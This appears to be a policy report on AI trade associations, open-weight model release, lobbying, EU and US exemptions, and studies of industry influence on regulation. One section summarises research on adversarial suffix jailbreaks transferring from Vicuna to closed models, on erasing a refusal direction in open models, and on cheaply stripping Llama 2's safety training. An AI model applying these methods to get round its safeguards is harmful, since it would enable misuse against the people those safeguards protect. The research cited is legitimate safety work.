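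Developers can avoid some of the legal risk by asking for a law. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together for government action, even if the result would restrict competition. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a pause that they might not be allowed to arrange among themselves.

Government supervision would also reduce SAFA's antitrust risk. Courts have shielded some of the securities industry's joint conduct from antitrust suits because the SEC closely supervises it. If Congress placed SAFA under a similar supervisor, members would be freer to agree on a delay, and the supervisor could reject rules that mainly kept out competitors.

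## What open model release changes

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it, repair its safeguards and withdraw it. Once the developer releases the weights, it can't do any of this with other people's copies. Open release therefore weakens an association's influence, much of which rests on its members' control of their models. It also divides the industry, because companies that profit from open models lobby against rules that developers of closed models could accept.

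### Safety research that needs the weights

Researchers can study open-weight models without permission. Some experiments require open weights because they measure or change a model's internal workings, which customers of a closed model cannot see.

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the open model Vicuna to find strings of characters that made it answer harmful requests. They needed the weights to calculate how each change to a string would affect the answer. The strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard too, so research on an open model exposed a weakness in closed ones. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that refusals in each depended on a single pattern of internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing. This helped explain how refusal works but also gave attackers a way to remove it with little computing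 power.

Researchers also use open weights to test defences. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models on data after filtering out text about dangerous biology. The models resisted later retraining on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The team released the models, so anyone can test the result by trying to break them.

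Open weights therefore limit an association's power over critics. If the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) ran a single access scheme and turned a researcher away, she could still study the best open models. Many of these would probably count as frontier models under the FMF's definition, which compares a model only with those at least 12 months old.

Companies still control a great deal. Downloaded weights contain no record of how customers use a model or what goes wrong. The largest open models also need many expensive chips, so a researcher without a grant may be allowed to study a model but unable to run it. And an open model is an imperfect substitute for a closed one that has different training and safeguards.

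### How long a members' rule can hold

A rule from the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would bind only its members. A developer in Paris or Beijing could ignore it, and so could anyone who modified a model a member had already released.

If an association's members agree to withhold a new capability from the public, such as skill at breaking into a certain kind of computer system, the restriction delays public access at most until a non-member releases an open model with the same capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. At that lag, even a restriction kept for years would delay access by only about four months. If the members lifted it after two months, the delay would be two months.

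Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The table shows the delay at both ends of that range.

| Length of the members' restriction | Delay if open models are 4 months behind | Delay if open models are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| No end date | 4 months | 7 months |

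The calculation assumes that some non-member will release the capability openly, that no law stops it, and that people can afford to run the model. It also assumes that a gap measured across many tests holds for the particular capability, which may be wrong. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that two security evaluations found Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If the evaluations were right, a members' rule on hacking would cause no delay. They probably used different tests from the AI Security Institute's.

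The most doubtful assumption is that the restriction leaves the lag unchanged. Some developers catch up by distillation, training on the outputs of a closed model. They cannot easily do this with a model the public cannot use, so withholding one might lengthen the lag. The four-month estimate comes from a period when competitors could use most leading models.

A four-month delay could be valuable in cybersecurity if members gave software makers early access and those makers fixed flaws before attackers had the same tool. It would be less valuable in biology. In a statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei worried that capable models might help people weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

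Once an outsider releases a comparable open model, association members that keep a restriction lose customers without making anyone much safer. An association could sensibly write its rule to let members lift the restriction at that point, but members would then have a commercial reason to declare open models comparable too early.

Open release causes a similar problem for incident reporting. A closed developer can find misuse in its own logs, but an open developer may learn of an attack only if a victim or journalist traces it to the model. An association's private reports will therefore cover closed models much better than open ones, even if every open developer joins and reports honestly.

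### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023 with more than 50 members, including the chipmakers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and many universities. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, which have their own roles in AI safety, also joined.

The alliance's members work together on open data, tools for evaluating models and training for developers. One project, for example, collects data with a known origin and licence, so that people who train models can check that they may use it. This work benefits the public as well as the companies that pay for it. IBM sells software and consulting built around open models, and AMD and Intel sell chips that run them. The alliance's membership list does not show how much each company contributes.

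The alliance argues in its campaigns that safety rules that appear neutral can effectively ban open models. The argument is strong against rules that require control after release, such as a duty to shut down every copy, because an open developer cannot comply. It is much weaker against a duty to test a model before release, because an open developer can run the same tests as a closed one. The open developer also has more reason to test, since it cannot correct a mistake later.

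The US government has sometimes agreed with the alliance. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict them for now. Many academics had also opposed restrictions, so the recommendation is weak evidence of the alliance's influence.

### The July 2026 letter

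The largest campaign for open models came from a loose coalition with no dues or board. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. A White House official accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. On July 23, nearly 200 start-ups asked the White House to protect open models, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026). The larger companies published a letter supporting open models the next day.

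The original letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories:

- **Technology companies:** Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Box, ServiceNow, CrowdStrike, Telnyx and Replit
- **AI developers and platforms:** Mistral, Hugging Face, Perplexity, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs and Arena
- **Investors:** Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Emergence Capital
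- **Others:** Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, the American Innovators Network and Mariana Minerals

They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared data and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted officials to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying, and to address the copying with narrow rules.

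OpenAI and Google signed the letter after early coverage had presented it as a revolt against them and Anthropic. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories on July 24, including OpenAI. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 by August 3, including Amazon, Google and SpaceX. Anthropic is the only FMF member not on that list.

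The number of signatures overstates how many separate interests supported the letter. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, both signed, as did Red Hat and its owner, IBM. Signing also didn't commit anyone to releasing a model, so a company that sells only closed models could endorse the letter without changing what it does.

According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter. Microsoft rents out computing power for both open and closed models, so it can profit whichever a customer chooses. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reported that many customers were already complaining about the price of closed models, and that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had argued that running open models in-house would help control costs.

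The coalition also overlaps with the industry's election spending. Andreessen Horowitz, an original signatory, is the largest funder of Leading the Future, while Anthropic, the main absentee, is the best-known funder of the rival group Public First. The letter's effect on policy is harder to judge, because officials who already wanted stronger American open models had their own reason to be careful about restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had recently met developers to discuss how American open models could match Chinese ones, according to a post that thezvi quoted.

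### Nvidia and Meta

Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X, writing that the world needs both open and closed frontier models. He then went to Washington to lobby in person. He met people including Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who had called for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models a week earlier, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. The meeting did not obviously change Warner's mind. He told a reporter that going "pedal to the metal" with no guardrails was the wrong way to win the AI race.

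On September 3 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open. Hugging Face is the best-known site for downloading open models, which makes it one of the few places where anyone could enforce a rule on them. It could require safety test results before hosting a model, ask users to identify themselves or remove a dangerous release. These measures would make dangerous models harder to find, though they wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded, and developers could use another site.

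Nvidia would make these decisions as the site's owner, without the consent of any association. More downloads may lead to more chip sales, which gives Nvidia a reason to host nearly everything. It also has a reason to be selective, because a disaster involving a model from its own site would hurt it more than it would have hurt an independent start-up.

Meta's position is less consistent. It co-founded the AI Alliance and signed the letter, and Mark Zuckerberg has warned in the *Wall Street Journal* against concentrating power over AI in a few companies. Yet, like OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta now sells access to its best models instead of releasing their weights, so its support for openness is a poor guide to what it will release. It might still benefit from open models that push down its competitors' prices, or want to keep the option of releasing its own.

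### Exemptions in Europe and America

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest exemption for open models. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 exempted many open-source components but expressly excluded foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, from the exemption. A month later, GitHub, Hugging Face and several non-profits published a joint paper asking for lighter rules on open-source development. That autumn, after lobbying by European developers such as Mistral, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving foundation models to codes of conduct.

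The final Act, from 2024, gives these groups part of what they wanted for open models. It sets four basic duties for providers of general-purpose models and exempts providers of open ones from two: preparing technical documentation for regulators and giving information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and details of its architecture, under a licence that lets others use, change and share the model. According to the Commission's guidelines, a licence that allows only research or excludes companies with many users does not qualify.

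The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Legislators therefore accepted that small open developers needed relief but rejected the idea that openness makes the most capable models safe. In February 2024, after negotiators had settled the main terms of the Act, Mistral launched its best model as a closed product, which shows why an exemption should depend on how a model is released, not on which company releases it.

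In California, the same dispute centred on who should be responsible for modified copies. Early critics of SB 1047 feared that its shutdown requirement would make open release illegal. Senator Scott Wiener narrowed the requirement to copies the developer still controlled. Another amendment made anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a covered model responsible for the result. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent cheaper modifications from enabling a catastrophe. Open developers objected that they could not foresee everything strangers would do with a model. Supporters thought developers should consider those uses before a release they could not reverse.

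The federal FRONTIER Act revived the argument in 2026. thezvi reports that one early critic conceded the bill would not end open-source AI but condemned it because a regulator could later change the thresholds. He replied that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever officials decide. He had not yet read the whole bill, but his point applies to any law of this kind. Legislators could meet part of the critic's objection by writing the thresholds into the law, so that changing them would take another vote.

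The AI Kill Switch Act avoids the dispute by covering only models that a company hosts. No developer could switch off every copy of an open model, so requiring it would in effect ban open release. But this means the bill doesn't cover the models that are hardest to stop. It could also encourage a developer to release weights to escape the shutdown requirement, though giving away a valuable model would usually cost far more than installing a shutdown system.

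### The case that safety rules favour large developers

The White House adviser David Sacks complained about fixed costs in his November 30 reply to Amodei. He said large developers could absorb them, "especially when their product is a single model family", as quoted in Ya Libnan, but argued that such rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses now use.

Open model release adds to the usual complaint about compliance costs for small companies, because those costs could depend on the number of models as well as on revenue. Suppose compliance costs $1 million per model. A large developer with one family of models pays $1 million. A small firm that adapts an open model for 50 clients pays $50 million if each version legally counts as a new model, and nothing if the original developer remains responsible.

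Sacks also objected to a proposed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Few small developers that train their own models would reach it. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours, or about $14 million. But a firm that makes small changes to a large open model could exceed it immediately if the law also counted the original training.

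Legislators can fix this by counting only the modification, or by exempting small changes. The Commission's guidelines, for example, generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Sacks's argument is therefore a better reason to draft the law carefully than to have no law. In July, Amodei had praised proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models developed by start-ups and academics.

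In a July podcast, Sacks also accused Anthropic of not wanting competition. He argued that treating Chinese open models as stolen goods would hurt American firms that build on them, such as the start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor (ChinaTechNews, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Amodei denies wanting to ban American businesses from using Chinese models. He argues that a ban would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments.

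In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they were worried, and to stop asking for evaluators to police "competitors who aren't even at the frontier" (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). Anthropic's later six-week delay used up about a third of a four-month lead, so a company can slow down alone for a while but not often. This supports Amodei's case for a rule that covers everyone, and also confirms that such a rule would protect his company's lead.

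The planned SAFA raises the same suspicion. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that it will become a barrier to entry and that open developers in particular will have little say in its standards. Open developers left out of its first assessments could still come under its standards once their models are capable enough, and would then face tests that three closed competitors designed.

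Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, pointed out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This answers the fear that rules would cripple AI but only partly answers Sacks, because an industry can thrive with a handful of large firms and no newcomers, as the large passenger jet industry does.

### The case that open releases need rules of their own

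The letter's signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Removing safeguards is also cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models, including the largest, with one graphics processor and less than $200. Defences have since improved, but a developer that discovers a new way to remove safeguards cannot update the copies people already have.

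Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability works worst for open models, because a victim might never identify the person who modified the model, and the original developer may have given it away. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, cover software but exempt open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability and thinks that obeying a safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits, as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

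Supporters of open models reply that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see. The signatories argued that defenders need tools as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face's reliance on an open model to investigate its break-in supports this argument, but one case cannot establish that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Amodei thinks they are at least as likely to help attackers more. The balance may also differ between hacking and biology, because defenders can patch vulnerable software but cannot remove people's vulnerability to disease in the same way.

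He proposes to settle the matter by testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The test would affect the two differently, because a closed model could pass if its safeguards work, while a realistic test of an open model would have to assume that someone will remove them. Above some level of capability, open models would fail and closed ones would pass, so a neutral rule could end open release at the frontier. Supporters of the test would consider that the correct result if the danger were real. Opponents would want proof of the danger first, and much of the evidence would come from tests that closed developers helped to design.

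Amodei also acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. Without that agreement, an American law could stop Meta or Nvidia, but not Moonshot, from releasing a dangerous model. The law would then have the same weakness as a rule that binds only an association's members, and would delay general access only until a foreign developer caught up.

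## What studies show about the size of the influence

To measure an association's influence, a researcher needs to know what the government would have done without it, which nobody can observe. If a policy matches an association's request, the government may have adopted it anyway.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 shows how hard it is to measure the industry's influence. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January and called for the plan, and the public then had until March 15 to comment, according to Government Technology. About 10,000 comments arrived, including some 755 from companies, non-profits, academics and other organisations (IAPP's *AI in every home*). *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that companies disagreed on much but broadly favoured light regulation. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) called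 the final plan the industry's "dream". Comparing the companies' requests with the plan would show plenty of agreement, but Trump had chosen his direction before the comments came in. Companies may have persuaded him earlier, or he may have already agreed with them.

A trade group's success rate can mislead in the same way as a super PAC's win rate. If officials grant six of the group's ten requests but had already planned to grant five of those six, the group has changed only one decision. A campaign group that wins two requests that officials had not planned to grant has changed more.

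Successful agenda-setting is even harder to detect. If an association convinces legislators that a subject isn't worth a bill, researchers have no text to compare or votes to count.

### What policy experts reported

Researchers can instead ask people who watch the process closely. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

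| Channel | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling what officials know | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 |

These numbers measure how widely the experts recognised each channel, not how much it changes policy. They are also dated, since the interviews took place about 18 months before the super PAC Leading the Future launched. This timing may explain why so few experts stressed donations, though one other expert correctly predicted that donations would become more important.

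The experts said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that large companies could have more control over an association's decisions. One expert called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence" because governments often defer to it. If so, an association's letter may persuade legislators partly because they assume, often wrongly, that all the members agree with it.

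Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI amounted to regulatory capture at the time, though many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the danger that David Sacks and other critics of the large developers emphasise. Start-up founders would probably have worried more about this danger, so the choice of experts may have affected the result.

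Wei and colleagues recommended safeguards to make officials less dependent on companies, including more technical staff in government, public computing infrastructure, and independent funding for academics and auditors. They also wanted outsiders to have more access before anyone drafts a bill, because the first draft often determines what legislators argue about later. Limits on donations would have little effect at that stage.

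### Tactics in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage for signs of industry influence. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture. Two people read each of 100 articles, drawn from two very different sets, and noted which mechanisms it described. They found 249 instances.

| | Articles the researchers had collected | Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
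| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that reported lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that reported a "revolving door" between government and industry | 24% | 5% |

The first set was a random sample of 100 articles that the researchers had gathered over months of discussing regulatory capture. The second came from a systematic search for coverage around three global AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles as coverage of those events, but only the Reuters articles covered them.

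Lobbying appears in ten of the 25 articles in the first set but only about two of the 75 from Reuters, so how common a tactic seemed depended heavily on how the researchers chose articles. Neither figure measures how much lobbying took place, because most of it happens out of reporters' sight.

The total of 249 is also not a count of cases of capture, because an article could count even if the tactic failed or had no effect on policy. The list of mechanisms includes lobbying, political donations, exaggerating what AI can do, complaining about unfair rules and breaking copyright law. The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, so another team using the same list could easily reach a different total.

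Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Their work is more useful as a record of public arguments. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Trade groups made similar arguments against New York's RAISE Act. The study's list of mechanisms also includes standard-setting by industry consortia, but it was not among the ten most common. That probably reflects what journalists write about more than how much standards matter.

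### Who brings evidence to regulators

Some critics fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They excluded very short comments and mass campaigns, then used a language model to find the sources each comment cited.

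Trade groups and coalitions were also counted separately from companies. The table shows how often each kind of commenter cited sources compared with companies, for comments of the same length. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
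| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |

Companies cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. Trade groups cited about as much research as companies but over three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave the legal case to their associations. Only seven of the 443 research works that trade groups cited were their own.

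These results are evidence against the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with research through public comments. But companies' main advantage may be their unpublished knowledge. A developer that describes an internal test in one sentence, with no citation, could affect a decision more than a university that cites 50 papers. Companies can also share information in private meetings. The researchers could not test whether any of the evidence changed a policy, because many of the proposals had not led to regulation.

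### Comparing requests with final rules

A direct test would check how much of what each group asked for appeared in the final text. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI associations. The nearest equivalent, *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), examined 36 pollution rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and 70,075 comments on them.

Fan and Yao split the rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. They then used language models to match comments to the obligations they addressed, and compared the proposed and final wording. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest.

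That gap of 17.5 percentage points may overstate the effect of commenting, because some rules attract more comments and also change more for other reasons. When the researchers compared obligations within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most of the obligations that the EPA revised had received no comments. An association that objected to obligations at random would therefore see about half of them change, though not necessarily in the way it wanted.

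Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made little difference to whether the EPA revised it. The EPA revised 62% of obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68% of those that at least one supported, a gap that could be due to chance.

The study compares only organisations with individuals, and its organisations include charities as well as businesses, so it does not give a success rate for trade associations. It separates the two groups roughly, using the titles of comments. Organisations were the majority of commenters on 87% of the heavily discussed obligations that the EPA merely reworded, compared with 57% of those it changed in substance. This does not fit the simple view that organised interests rewrite the rules, but organisations may just comment on different kinds of rules than individuals do.

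Other research on business influence is mixed. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found in 2006 that business commenters influenced federal rules and other commenters did not. According to Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall compared the positions of more than 1,000 groups and companies with the outcomes of 70 proposed EU laws. They concluded in 2015 that business was less successful than citizen groups, largely because it was often defending existing policy against proposals to change it. Lobbyists for AI developers also often defend existing policy, so they could lose most of their arguments over a bill's wording and still be powerful enough to keep other bills from being proposed.

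### The number of AI lobbyists

The consumer group Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, searched federal lobbying reports for AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres. It found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022 (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026, *Generative Influence*).

The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 of these lobbyists, more than any company. The Information Technology Industry Council had 45, as many as Google, and Business Roundtable had 42. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbying, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other clients accounted for 18%. These percentages count a lobbyist once for each client, so a person who worked for five companies counts five times.

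The figures are good evidence that business has far more lobbyists than its critics do, but much weaker evidence about AI safety. A lobbyist who reported AI work once in 2025 counts the same as one who worked on nothing else all year. Software companies accounted for less than a third of the corporate lobbying, while hospitals, drug makers and retailers also had dozens of lobbyists each. Many of these lobbyists may have no view on frontier models.

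Tanglis and O'Grady also claim that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but a count of lobbyists can't establish that. More AI bills give companies more reason to lobby, so some of the growth may be a response to the threat of regulation. The total also includes any lobbyists who were asking Congress for stricter rules.

### What a lobbying report leaves out

A lobbying report can reveal little. For example, *Feeling the Elephant*, by cainhillier, describes a filing showing that Microsoft paid the lobbying firm West Front Strategies $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024.

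| In the report | Missing |
|---|---|
| A total of $60,000 | How much of it went to AI |
| The names of three lobbyists | How long each of them spent on AI |
| A list of subjects, including AI, cloud computing, privacy, surveillance and antitrust | Which subjects mattered most |
| Two patent bills | Whether Microsoft supported them |
| – | Which legislators or staff the lobbyists spoke to |

The amount spent on AI could be almost nothing or nearly the full $60,000. Dividing the total by the number of subjects would give a precise but meaningless figure. Public Citizen's method would probably count all three people as AI lobbyists however much was spent on AI.

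A trade association's report has the same gaps, and it also doesn't show which members wanted the lobbying. The US Chamber of Commerce lobbies on many issues, including tax and trade, so its total spending is even less informative about AI than Microsoft's payment. Associations can also choose to report under a tax-law definition of lobbying that includes state lobbying and appeals to the public, so two associations' totals may cover different activities.

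Keyword searches of the reports can return irrelevant filings and miss relevant ones. cainhillier found that "safety" could refer to protecting children online or to controlling advanced AI. Nearly all the earlier filings that mentioned federal preemption concerned financial institutions, because preemption of state AI laws became a prominent issue only in mid-2025. A search can also miss lobbying on competition policy that would affect AI developers but doesn't mention AI.

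### From influence to capture

To prove capture, researchers must show that industry influenced a policy and that the policy harms the public. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, promoting innovation and providing legal certainty. Someone who cares most about innovation might welcome an amendment that someone who cares most about preventing harm would call capture. Researchers would have to state which goal they were using and check whether the amendment set it back. It is too early to do that for the state laws on frontier models, since New York's has not yet taken effect.

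There is evidence that industry has many more lobbyists than its critics and that individual companies have won specific changes, such as Anthropic's amendments to California's SB 1047. But no study has tested whether lobbying is the reason Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, or whether AI policy as a whole would be stricter without the associations.

### Better disclosure

Congress could make lobbying reports more useful by requiring clients to break down their spending by subject and state their position on each bill. Rough ranges would be enough to distinguish an association that mentioned AI once from one that worked on little else. Congress could also require trade associations to disclose which members opposed a position, though members might then argue less openly.

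A public record of meetings would also help. According to one expert Wei and colleagues interviewed, 77% of the registered meetings that high-level European Commission members held on AI in 2023 were with industry. That shows who had access, but not what industry asked for or whether it got it.

The most valuable documents would be the written proposals that associations send to legislators, including their marked-up copies of bills. Researchers could compare these with later amendments and, if other groups' proposals were also public, calculate each group's success rate. Such a comparison would have helped explain the late changes to California's SB 53.

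Most of the experts doubted that transparency alone would do much to curb the industry's influence, and one thought disclosing meetings would help only slightly. Lobbyists might also make requests by phone to avoid leaving a record. But long bills are hard to amend without exchanging text, so some of the most detailed requests would probably still be in writing.
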